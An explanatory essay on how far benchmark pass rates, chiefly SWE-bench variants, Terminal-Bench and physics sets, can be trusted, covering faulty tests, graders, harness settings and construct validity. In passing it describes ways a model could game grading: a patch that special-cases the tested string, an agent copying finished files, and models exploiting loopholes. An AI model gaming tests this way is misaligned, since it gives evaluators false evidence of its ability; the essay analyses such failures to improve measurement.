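# Can a pass rate on a fixed evaluation set be trusted as evidence of how an AI model behaves?

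## What a pass rate is and what it is taken to show

In a typical automated evaluation, an evaluator tests an AI model on a fixed list of tasks (the *evaluation set*), marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reports the share of passes (the *pass rate*). People usually call an evaluation set a *benchmark* once many developers use it. Companies publish pass rates when they announce new models and consult them when they judge how risky a model has become. Customers also consult them when they choose what to buy.

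The practice is older than language models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which in the late 1980s needed to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. DARPA replaced grand promises with narrow problems, released data for building systems, and scored the systems on data their builders had not seen. Scores are now used for more than funding decisions. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, describes automated benchmark evaluations as a common "measurement instrument" but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. If a pass rate is a measurement, it needs an account of what it measures and how the result is produced.

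### From one bug to a percentage

SWE-bench is a good case to follow because its workings are public. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects (*SWE-bench*, 2023). They kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each repair and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. A year later, OpenAI hired software developers to screen the tasks and released a subset of 500 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The subset no longer measures the strongest models well. OpenAI has stopped reporting it, citing faulty tests and models that had seen solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

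One task that OpenAI printed as a model of good quality concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The error message stated that the code used a variable named `kern` before giving it a value. An attempt at this task runs roughly like this:

1. The *harness*, the software that runs the evaluation from end to end, sets up a clean copy of SymPy as it stood before the repair.
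2. The *scaffold* gives the model the text of the issue, tools for reading and editing the code, and a working loop: the model requests an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The model does not see the tests.
3. When the model stops, the harness takes its edits as a patch, applies the patch to the clean copy, adds the test code that SymPy's developers wrote for their own repair, and runs the tests.
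4. The *grader*, in this case those tests, delivers the verdict. The new test line asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. Older tests that passed before the repair have to pass still, so that the patch does not break something else. In the original SWE-bench the median task has 51 such additional tests.
5. The harness adds up the verdicts over all tasks and prints the percentage.

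Each task is graded pass or fail. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) used the official grading service, which counts a partial repair, a repair that breaks other code and a missing patch as the same failure. If 400 of the 500 patches pass, the pass rate is 80%, close to the best score that OpenAI cited in February 2026 (80.9%). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, however, covers only the 484 tasks that the research group could validate on its own machines, so 80% there means about 387 repairs.

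In other evaluations, the grader is a program that compares an answer with a key, a second language model (a *judge model*), or a person. The choice of grader matters most when a model acts as an agent, taking many steps with tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with the words "Your flight has been booked." A grader that reads only the transcript, meaning the full record of the attempt, can pass the agent even if the booking database contains no reservation. A grader with access to the database would fail it. The guide also points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and its scaffold, so the pass rate describes the two together. It adds that because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often make several attempts at each task, in which case the pass rate may be a share of attempts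 rather than of tasks.

### Four claims that share one number

Once 80% is in print, people use it to support at least four claims:

- The tool printed 80%.
- 80% of the attempts met the intended standard.
- The model would pass about 80% of similar tasks.
- The model has the ability, or behaves this way, in use.

Anyone with the logs can verify a reported pass rate of 80% by checking that the harness ran the model and tasks the evaluator names and added up the results correctly. These checks do not yet show anything about the quality of the model's work.

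The claim that 80% of the attempts met the intended standard assumes that the grader's verdicts agree with that standard. In the `kernS` task, the user wanted a function that stops crashing on a certain kind of input, but the new test line tries only one expression. A patch that watched for that exact string and returned the expected answer would pass without repairing anything. Such an attempt would be a *false pass*; a sound repair that the tests reject would be a *false fail*. OpenAI's annotator gave the task the best possible mark because the test would accept every valid solution, but that judgement concerns false fails and does not rule out false passes. A pass can be false whether or not the model meant to cheat. A 2025 NIST note on models that exploit loopholes held that a violation of the evaluator's intent is what matters for the validity of a measurement, whatever the model's intent.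 Errors can also cancel out in the total. With 40 false passes and 40 false fails, the pass rate would still be 80%, even though 80 of the 500 verdicts were wrong.

The claim about similar tasks is a statistical one. Write xᵢ = 1 if the model passes task i and xᵢ = 0 if it fails. The printed figure is an average over the n tasks in the set,

pass rate = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

while the claim concerns the expected value of x for a fresh task from some wider population (the model's *generalised accuracy*, as distinct from its *benchmark accuracy* on these very tasks). Freiesleben and Zezulka, who put the matter in terms of errors instead of passes, give three conditions that together license the step. The tasks must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from one distribution. And there must be enough of them. The authors add that weaker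 versions of these conditions sometimes suffice, usually at the price of wider error bounds.

The condition about draws defines "similar", and SWE-bench Verified fits it poorly because nobody drew its 500 tasks at random from the work of programmers. The tasks are accepted fixes, each with tests, to a dozen well-maintained public libraries. Most are also short. OpenAI's annotators estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer under fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. A pass rate of 80% on such tasks is a poor basis for predicting how a model would do in a month of work on a company's private code.

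Even a small change in the population can change the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss researchers who re-created ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, by following the original method for collecting images. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking held. A score can therefore be reliable for comparing models but wrong as a forecast of how often one of them will succeed.

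Claims about ability or behaviour in use go further still. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for "model autonomy", a risk category in its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities. The *target property* was a model's capacity to act on its own, but the tasks were bug repairs, and OpenAI warned that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of that risk. Freiesleben and Zezulka break the inference from a score to such a claim into smaller steps. Performance has to hold up on other relevant benchmarks; the tasks, data and scoring rule have to represent the activity the evaluator cares about; and if somebody is going to act on the score, the rule for acting on it has to serve their purpose. A claim about behaviour also assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in testing.

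A pass rate of 80% is a share of tasks, but it is also easy to misread as a share of ability. *Measurement Without Validity*, a 2026 paper on agent evaluation, denies that a score of 82% shows an agent to have 82% of the intended capability. Repairing four bugs in five does not amount to having four fifths of a programmer's skill, and it isn't clear what four fifths of that skill would mean.

### Readings and results

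Philosophers of measurement have standard terms for the difference between a printed figure and what people conclude from it, which Eran Tal sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. An *indication* is a property of the instrument in its final state, such as digits on a display, marks on a questionnaire or bits in a memory. A *measurement outcome* is a claim about the object being measured, normally with a unit and an estimate of uncertainty, such as "the mass of object a is 20±1 grams with a probability of 68%". Inferring an outcome from an indication requires assumptions about the object, the instrument, the surroundings and the calibration. For instance, a measuring rod lengthens as it warms, so a careful surveyor corrects the reading with an equation for thermal expansion, which adds its own uncertainties.

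On this account the printed 80% is an indication, and the other three claims are candidate outcomes. Tal stresses that the same indications can yield different outcomes, depending on how one models the process that produced them. An evaluator who takes the tests to be faultless will read 400 passes as 400 repairs. One who suspects that the model remembered some of the repairs may accept all 400 and still infer much less about its skill at debugging. Neither has misread the display. (Anthropic's guide uses "outcome" for something else, the final state of the environment, such as the reservation in the database. That state is what a grader inspects, and not a conclusion about the model.)

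The rod has a physical theory behind it. For mental abilities the nearest equivalent is a statistical model of test-taking. The simplest that Tal discusses, the Rasch model, relates the probability P that a person answers an item correctly to the person's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = θ − b.

Psychologists check whether the answers to a questionnaire fit this pattern and, if they do, use it to infer abilities from raw scores. But a good fit does not determine what θ is. The equation would look the same if θ were comprehension of English or practice with questionnaires.

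Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, draw a related distinction between data and phenomena in science generally. *Data* are the records an experiment produces, such as photographs, instrument readings and error rates, and they serve as evidence for *phenomena*, which are stable features of the world. In one of their examples, an experimenter estimates the melting point of lead from the mean of many scattered readings, and no single reading need equal it. Each reading also depends on the purity of the sample, the thermometer and the attention of the observer, so the data are specific to the set-up that produced them. A phenomenon should appear under different procedures, so Bogen and Woodward suspect an artefact if an effect appears in only one very specialised body of data.

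Transcripts, test logs, verdicts and the pass rate that summarises them are data in this sense, while the phenomenon is what the model can do with unfamiliar code. Averaging the thermometer readings for lead works because the experimenter assumes that there is no systematic error and that the remaining disturbances are small, independent and equally likely to raise or lower the reading. A wrong test in a fixed evaluation set breaks that assumption. It is wrong in the same direction on every run, so a hundred more runs will repeat the error rather than average it out.

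### Construct validity

Psychologists met the problem of θ long before anyone tested language models. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) use the word *construct* for a postulated attribute of people that test performance supposedly reflects. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl say that a tester must examine it whenever a test is used to measure a quality that is not "operationally defined", meaning that the test procedure itself does not define the quality. The tester then has to ask which constructs account for the differences in scores.

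Their worked example is a test X whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That figure needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. But if somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, another explanation is that X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. Further studies have to separate the two explanations. If X also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness (.45) and with an established anxiety scale (.68), but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class, the ambition explanation becomes hard to defend. The whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations, supports the claim that X measures anxiety.

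A high score on a coding benchmark might reflect skill at debugging, memory of the particular repairs it tests, or a knack for guessing what hidden tests check. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain that a benchmark's designers have to defend: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim. For GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Each link can fail independently, and in the paper's review of 445 language-model benchmarks, only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity.

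*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) holds that the systematic lack of such evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". This criticism has force against claims about reasoning, autonomy or harmlessness, but it is too sweeping for pass rates in general, because not every user of a test needs it to measure an underlying construct. Cronbach and Meehl allow that when a test is a sample of the very work that interests the tester, performance on it may be an end in itself. For example, a firm that builds an evaluation set from its own bug tracker, and wants to know only how a model will do on more such bugs, has to get the sampling and grading right but doesn't need a theory of coding ability.

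This reflects a dispute over whether validity belongs to a test or to a particular interpretation or use of its score. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom, whom Tal quotes, holds the first view. He says a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. On that view, if language models have no single trait corresponding to "coding ability", no benchmark can be valid for it. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as complementary and work with the second, which suits pass rates better because the same 80% pass rate can be good evidence for a claim about similar tasks but bad evidence for a claim about autonomy.

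### How much a score should change a belief

A pass is weak evidence that a model has an ability if a model without the ability would probably have passed too. This is true even if the model did use the ability to pass. Bogen and Woodward make a similar point about the detection of weak neutral currents (a kind of particle interaction) at CERN in 1973, where physicists took about 290,000 photographs and counted roughly 100 as evidence. Other interactions can leave tracks that look the same, and unless the experimenters control for these, even the photographs that neutral currents did produce are not reliable evidence of them.

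The *likelihood ratio* makes this exact. For a given score it is

likelihood ratio = P(score, if the model has the ability) / P(score, if the model lacks it).

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test that the model has the ability equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, even a high score doesn't change the odds.

Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds that a model can repair bugs in unfamiliar code, and that 90% of models with this ability would score 80% or more on the evaluation set, compared with 10% of models without it. A score of 80% or more is then nine times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it (0.9 / 0.1 = 9). If the model scores that high, the evaluator's odds should go from 1:1 to 9:1, which means 90% confidence that the model has the ability. A sceptic who started at odds of 1:9 would end at even odds on the same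 result.

If the repairs are public and many models have trained on them, so that 60% of the models without the ability reach 80% from memory, the ratio for the same score drops to 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The evaluator who began at even odds should then be only 60% confident that the model has the ability. Leaked answers weaken a score below 80% less as evidence. Its ratio moves from 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, to 0.1 / 0.4, or one quarter, which still takes even odds down to a 20% chance that the model has the ability.

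The numbers are invented. Because ability comes in degrees, a full calculation would compare many levels of it instead of two, but the denominator would matter just as much. Adding tasks does not necessarily shrink the denominator. A larger set reduces the effect of luck on a score, but a model that passes from memory will do as well on 5,000 published repairs as on 500 if it has seen them all.

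## Faulty tasks, tests and answer keys

A wrong instruction, test or reference answer distorts every run in the same way. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A task produces false fails if it rejects any solution that satisfies its instruction, and false passes if it accepts any that doesn't.

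### What goes wrong in a task

Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench and its successors to confirm their own repairs, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI gives an example from Pylint, a code checker for Python. A user filed an issue asking for the tool's class diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers put part of their repair in a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. If another repair draws the right diagrams but has no function of that name, the tests crash on import and the harness records a failure without checking any diagrams.

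Other tests check behaviour that the instruction leaves out. In a single pull request, SymPy's developers fixed three reported problems with `nthroot_mod`, which finds roots in modular arithmetic. The SWE-bench task describes only one of them, a missing root at zero, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

Dan and colleagues tested directly whether missing text causes such failures by repairing the instructions of SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks in several programming languages. One task asks for a scan of installed Mac applications. The hidden test requires the name `Sample`, but a model that followed the instructions would report `Sample.app`. No model configuration had solved this task. After the team added that the program should drop the `.app` ending, all five systems they tried solved it.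 Of 27 repaired tasks that they checked this way, 18 had not been solved by any earlier configuration, and every frontier system now solves 15.

Instructions can also mislead, and a model can fail a task because it followed them. In another SWE-bench Pro task, the instructions specify that a function takes an `Element`, but the test passes it a `Document`.

Tests that check too little produce false passes, whereas the faults above all produce false fails. One task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, requires a new cache, but its tests cover only error cases. A cache-reading function that always returns "false" therefore passes, as does a cache-writing function that does nothing. *every benchmark is broken*, an audit of a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, describes a task in which an agent has to recover lost changes to a website from its version history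 and merge them. The tests only compare the contents of the files, and finished copies are in a folder that the agent can open, so it could pass by copying them.

A wrong reference answer can produce both kinds of error, because correct answers fail and wrong answers that match it pass. For example, Flipt's developers once coded the operator "is not one of" to behave like "is one of". They later fixed the mistake, but SWE-bench Pro uses the tests from before the fix. One test checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, and requires the answer "false", so a model can pass the task only if it gets the operator wrong.

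### Two audits by OpenAI

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests enforced details of the implementation. In another 26 (18.8%), they tested for functionality missing from the description. The other 7 (5.1%) had other problems.

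The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks audited, not of the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty tasks out of the benchmark's 500, or 16.4%. This is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. The selection also limited the kinds of fault that OpenAI could find. Models tend to pass tasks with weak tests, so a sample of frequent failures would have included few such tasks.

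Faults gather among failures for a simple reason, and Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how strongly. He used the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, which two groups have relabelled by hand. By one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the 1,892 pictures that all 66 classifiers got "wrong", the share of wrong labels was 61%. The quantities obey

θ = π · c / f,

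where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of all pictures that every classifier fails, c the share of mislabelled pictures that every classifier fails, and θ the share of wrong labels among those failures. Here f is 3.8%, so c is about 21%. A mislabelled picture is more than five times as likely as the average picture to defeat every classifier.

The same process affects any benchmark as models improve. Suppose faults make 5% of the tasks impossible to pass. Those tasks account for about a fifth of the failures of a model that fails 20% of the sound tasks, but 84% of the failures of a model that fails only 1% of the sound tasks. The last few points below a perfect score then contain very little information about the model.

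Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests in all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two models to judge, from each task's instruction and tests, whether a competent developer could write a correct repair that would fail. They flagged a task only if both judgments were yes. On a held-out sample of tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. On the full benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the unflagged ones.

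Hard tasks would show the same gap, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests wherever they required something the instructions left open, then re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, but some would have passed any weaker test. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had faulted, 29% of failed patches also passed. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the re-run is not an independent check on the judging. The 117 is a plausible estimate, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for OpenAI's 82.

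OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review, based on their instructions, tests and records of attempts. OpenAI's analysis pipeline then marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, marked 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the share as about 30%. The two reviews differed most over weak tests, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the pipeline in 4.1%. The tasks that the filter did not flag were not reviewed in this way, so more of the benchmark may be broken.

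Dan and colleagues report a much higher figure. They fixed or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%, for their new version. But 247 of those had defects in the grading scripts or the software environment, and 21 went into a miscellaneous category. That leaves 212 tasks with unstated requirements, contradictions, leaked solutions or weak tests, or 29% of the set. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two teams may have faulted different tasks. The best system fails four of the 642 tasks in the new version. Memorization may have helped it, since the original repairs were public before the model existed, but its failures on the old version were clearly poor evidence of what it could not do.

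### Passing a broken task

On the old version, the best pass rate that OpenAI cites is 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then only 70% are sound, and a model cannot reach 80.3% on sound tasks alone. Write b for the share of broken tasks, s for the model's pass rate on the sound ones and k for its pass rate on the broken ones:

pass rate = (1 − b) · s + b · k.

Since s cannot exceed 1, the broken tasks' contribution, b · k, is at least 0.803 − 0.70 = 0.103, or 10.3 points of the score (about 75 tasks). This minimum assumes that the model passes every sound task. If it passed 90% of them, the broken tasks would have contributed 17.3 points. Under the same assumption that it passes every sound task, the minimum is 7.7 points with the pipeline's count of broken tasks and 14.4 with the engineers' count.

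It would be wrong to subtract those points and call the remainder the true score, because a pass on a broken task may still reflect skill. If the tests are too strict, the model may have written a sound repair and matched the hidden detail by following the conventions of the surrounding code or by luck. It may also have remembered the detail, as OpenAI suspects of some passes on SWE-bench Verified. If a model writes a new function and gives it the required name, `get_annotation`, the pass is some evidence of its skill with class diagrams, and possibly better evidence that it has seen the original repair.

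If the tests are too weak, an incomplete repair can pass. If they require wrong behaviour, as with Flipt's operator, a pass proves that the repair is wrong. The pass rate alone can't show how many passes came from faulty tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a pass rate of 80.3% is compatible with a perfect record on the sound tasks, but also with a record of 72% if the model passed every broken one ((0.803 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.719).

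The number of false passes found depends on how thoroughly the patches are checked. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests written by a language model, corrected the program that reads the test logs, and found 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two other estimates, 7.8% of passing patches from three systems on Verified and 12.75% of the patches from one early agent on SWE-bench. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the highest figure in *SWE-ABS*. They had a model write plausible but wrong variants of each reference repair and then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or 19.78%, and lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

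In one example from Yu and colleagues, a Django task asks for a change in how the program passes a database password to another program, through a setting that accepts only text. The original test uses a text password. They added a test with other kinds of input, such as a number, and 25 patches that had passed now failed because they don't convert the password to text first. That could be a real bug, but the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that are not text, so a strict reviewer could call the new test an unstated requirement. When they inspected their own tests, they found overly specific ones in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them before the final count. Some borderline cases probably remain, and 19.78% looks like a high estimate.

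Aggarwal and Hu's correction would instead raise scores. If every patch that passed their loosened tests counted as a success, the median submission in their top 30 would gain 45 tasks, or 9 points. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lower scores by an average of 14.56 points for the top 30 in their slightly earlier snapshot. Both corrections are probably too large, and they partly cancel, so a published score on SWE-bench Verified could still be roughly right.

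### Re-grading physics

Benchmarks with written answers have the same problems, as physicists found when they re-examined six of them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts apparent model errors into three classes. In a *model error*, the question and the answer key are sound and the model is wrong. In a *grader error*, the model's answer is right but the grader rejects it. In a *benchmark error*, the question or the key is defective.

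| Cause of the apparent error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 194 | 63% |
| Grader | 95 | 31% |
| Model | 19 | 6% |
| Total | 308 | 100% |

For one benchmark question, about the apparent angles between stars, the answer key gives −√2 as the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). This is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was right. Another question calls for an electron's time of flight but gives no distance or speed. Most of the grader errors came from programs that compare formulas. One of these programs gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6·P/18, which is the same quantity.

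The corrected scores are much higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written problems, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory. On a third set, CritPt, it rose from 32.3% to 87.5%.

These three increases do not deserve equal trust. For Humanity's Last Exam and the three benchmarks built from public exercises, the reviewers looked only at questions on which the grader had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. They could not find false passes that way, and the 6% in the table does not estimate how often the model errs. Reviewing only rejected answers also raises the corrected score. The team removed 86 defective questions from the 202 in Humanity's Last Exam, all from the model's failures. If all of the model's accepted answers had been to the remaining 116 questions, the removal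 alone would have raised the score from 47.3% to about 82%. Any defective questions among the 104 that the model "passed" stayed in. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often had the right answer to a question with a wrong key, so the excluded questions are not simply ones it could not do. That answers the concern that they dropped hard questions, but they still did not check the passes.

CMT-Benchmark provides clearer evidence because specialists reviewed all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers, and the same procedure graded those answers before and after the repairs. The specialists found defects in 30 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. On CritPt, the repairs explain little of the rise in score. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 unrepaired questions when graded against answers derived by the team's own experts. The official key is not public, so the team could not check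 whether the key or the official grading accounts for the difference from the official score.

Experts do not always agree on what counts as a fault. Two reviewers independently labeled 196 of the rejected answers and disagreed on 56 (28.6%). Most of these disagreements were about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. In 22 cases (11% of the 196), the reviewers disagreed about whether the model had made a mistake.

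### Do rankings survive?

A common defence of faulty benchmarks is that every model takes the same faulty test. The scores may be too low or too high, but the better model should still come out ahead. The formula for passing broken tasks shows when this works. For two models A and B,

score A − score B = (1 − b)(s_A − s_B) + b(k_A − k_B).

Faulty tasks don't change which of two models ranks higher if both do equally well on them, or if the better model also does better on them. The ranking can reverse if the weaker model scores higher on the faulty tasks, for instance because it has memorized more of the hidden details. If 30% of tasks are faulty, a 10-point advantage on them outweighs a lead of up to 4.3 points on the sound ones.

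The best evidence for the defence comes from a repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its builders had checked the 89 tasks with unusual care before release, at an average of three hours of human review per task. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, nevertheless found defects in 28 of them (31%). In 16 tasks the instruction and the tests disagreed, in 12 something outside the task had changed since release, such as a software package or a web page, and in 8 the environment was at fault, with some tasks in more than one group. Where instruction and test disagreed, the team more often loosened the test, since stating the hidden requirement would have given agents part of the solution. (Dan and colleagues made the opposite choice for SWE-bench Pro, because they think that loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures.)

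Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points. The average pass rate on one programming task went from 5% to 80% once the tests accepted valid solutions. A few repairs lowered scores. The rate on a typesetting task fell from 53% to 37%, because the old checker had lost its reference text and had been accepting wrong answers.

The ranking changed little. Its Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.958, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.881 to 0.979. For n agents without ties the formula is

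ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places by which an agent moves. With 19 agents, 0.958 corresponds to a Σd² of 48, or a typical move of about one and a half places. The largest move was three. Someone who wants to know which agents are broadly strong and which are weak could have used the old ranking. Someone choosing between two neighbours could not have relied on it.

The repairs also helped some agents more than others. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported the largest gain, 12.1 points, for Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which climbed three places. The two weakest agents lost ground. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so repairing them made little difference to agents that rarely solve hard tasks. In this case, the faults had made the gap between strong and weak agents look smaller than it was.

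Rankings are less stable where scores are close. The top five agents that Yu and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified had scored between 76.4% and 78.8%, and each lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points under the stronger tests. The leader fell to fifth place and all 30 agents changed position. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.82. Loosening the tests has a similar effect. Aggarwal and Hu calculate that 28 of their 30 submissions would change rank, by up to ten places, if every rescued patch counted, though this is an upper bound.

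Older work on picture labels seems to support the defence only when errors are rare. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) recounts that correcting the labels of two standard test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, left the ranking of models on the full sets unchanged. One small model overtook a larger model from the same family only after researchers raised the share of originally mislabelled pictures by 6 percentage points. The errors they had found averaged about 3% across ten test sets, a tenth of the share of broken tasks that OpenAI estimates for SWE-bench Pro. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that rankings on the mislabelled pictures alone changed considerably once the labels were corrected.

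On two physics benchmarks, PHYBench and UGPhysics, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led the three main models before the corrections and GPT-5.6-Sol led afterwards. GPT-5.6-Sol had started last on PHYBench. The audit may account for part of this change, because it removed defective questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed but kept any that only Gemini had failed. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, where the experts chose questions for review without regard to GPT-5.6-Sol's answers, the order of the three models stayed the same.

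## How the software that runs the evaluation changes the score

Even when the tasks are sound and the answer keys are correct, two evaluators can get different pass rates for the same model because their harnesses run it under different conditions. A harness determines how the question is worded, how a program finds the answer in the model's output, what time, tools and memory are available, and how crashed attempts are handled.

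### Three versions of one test

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, included it in a public leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 48.8% there, although its developers had reported about 64%.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the software. The LLaMA team had adapted code from MMLU's creators, while the leaderboard ran a harness from the non-profit EleutherAI. Stanford's HELM project had a third implementation. All three put five solved examples before each question, and their prompts were almost the same. EleutherAI's prompt left out the line naming the subject and printed "Choices:" above the options. Only the original prompt lacked a "Question:" label.

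The programs differed more in how they read an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and each program used these probabilities in its own way:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest.
- HELM took the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary. If that token was "Zygote", the answer was wrong, even if the model preferred the right letter to the other three.
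- EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

EleutherAI's method lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of several weak ones. GPT-NeoX-20B rose from about 25%, the level of guessing, to 33%. Across the eight models that Hugging Face ran, the gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 38 points to 19. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B by 4 points with EleutherAI's program but lost to it by 7 or 8 with the others. Hugging Face did not vary the prompt and the reading method separately, so we can't tell from its figures how much each contributed, but scoring the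 full text of the answer is the more likely cause.

EleutherAI then changed its program to match the original. Published scores were still not comparable, because developers kept choosing their own prompts. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) described the same problem a year later.

Newer models usually reason in writing and then state an answer, which a program finds by searching for a pattern such as "Answer: C". The wording of a simple question seems to matter less for these models. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and found a different prompt in each. It also tested an open model from OpenAI, varying the prompt and the amount of randomness in the model's output. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

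Instructions matter more when the model is an agent, partly because the benchmark and the scaffold may each supply their own. AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, includes an instruction to return a blank answer if the agent cannot find the information. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran it in a scaffold whose instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark a separate field "false". Some models explained in the answer field why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation wrong. An extra instruction can also prevent false fails. Epoch AI tells models on SWE-bench Verified not to modify the tests, because a model might otherwise rename a function throughout the code, tests included, and then fail the original tests.

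### Running out of tokens or time

A limit on response length can lower the score of a model that reasons at length. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, and some of the companies that sell access to it set a lower limit. If the limit cuts off a response before the final answer, the harness records a failure. Epoch AI also found companies whose real limit was lower than the advertised one. Amazon's service, when used through the reseller OpenRouter, never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model scored the same at low, medium and high.

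A model's name does not always identify which model the harness tested. Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI, which hosts models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day that version was released and kept the old address. An evaluation that was running during the switch would have averaged the results of two models. The programming interface can also change the score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one that many harnesses use.

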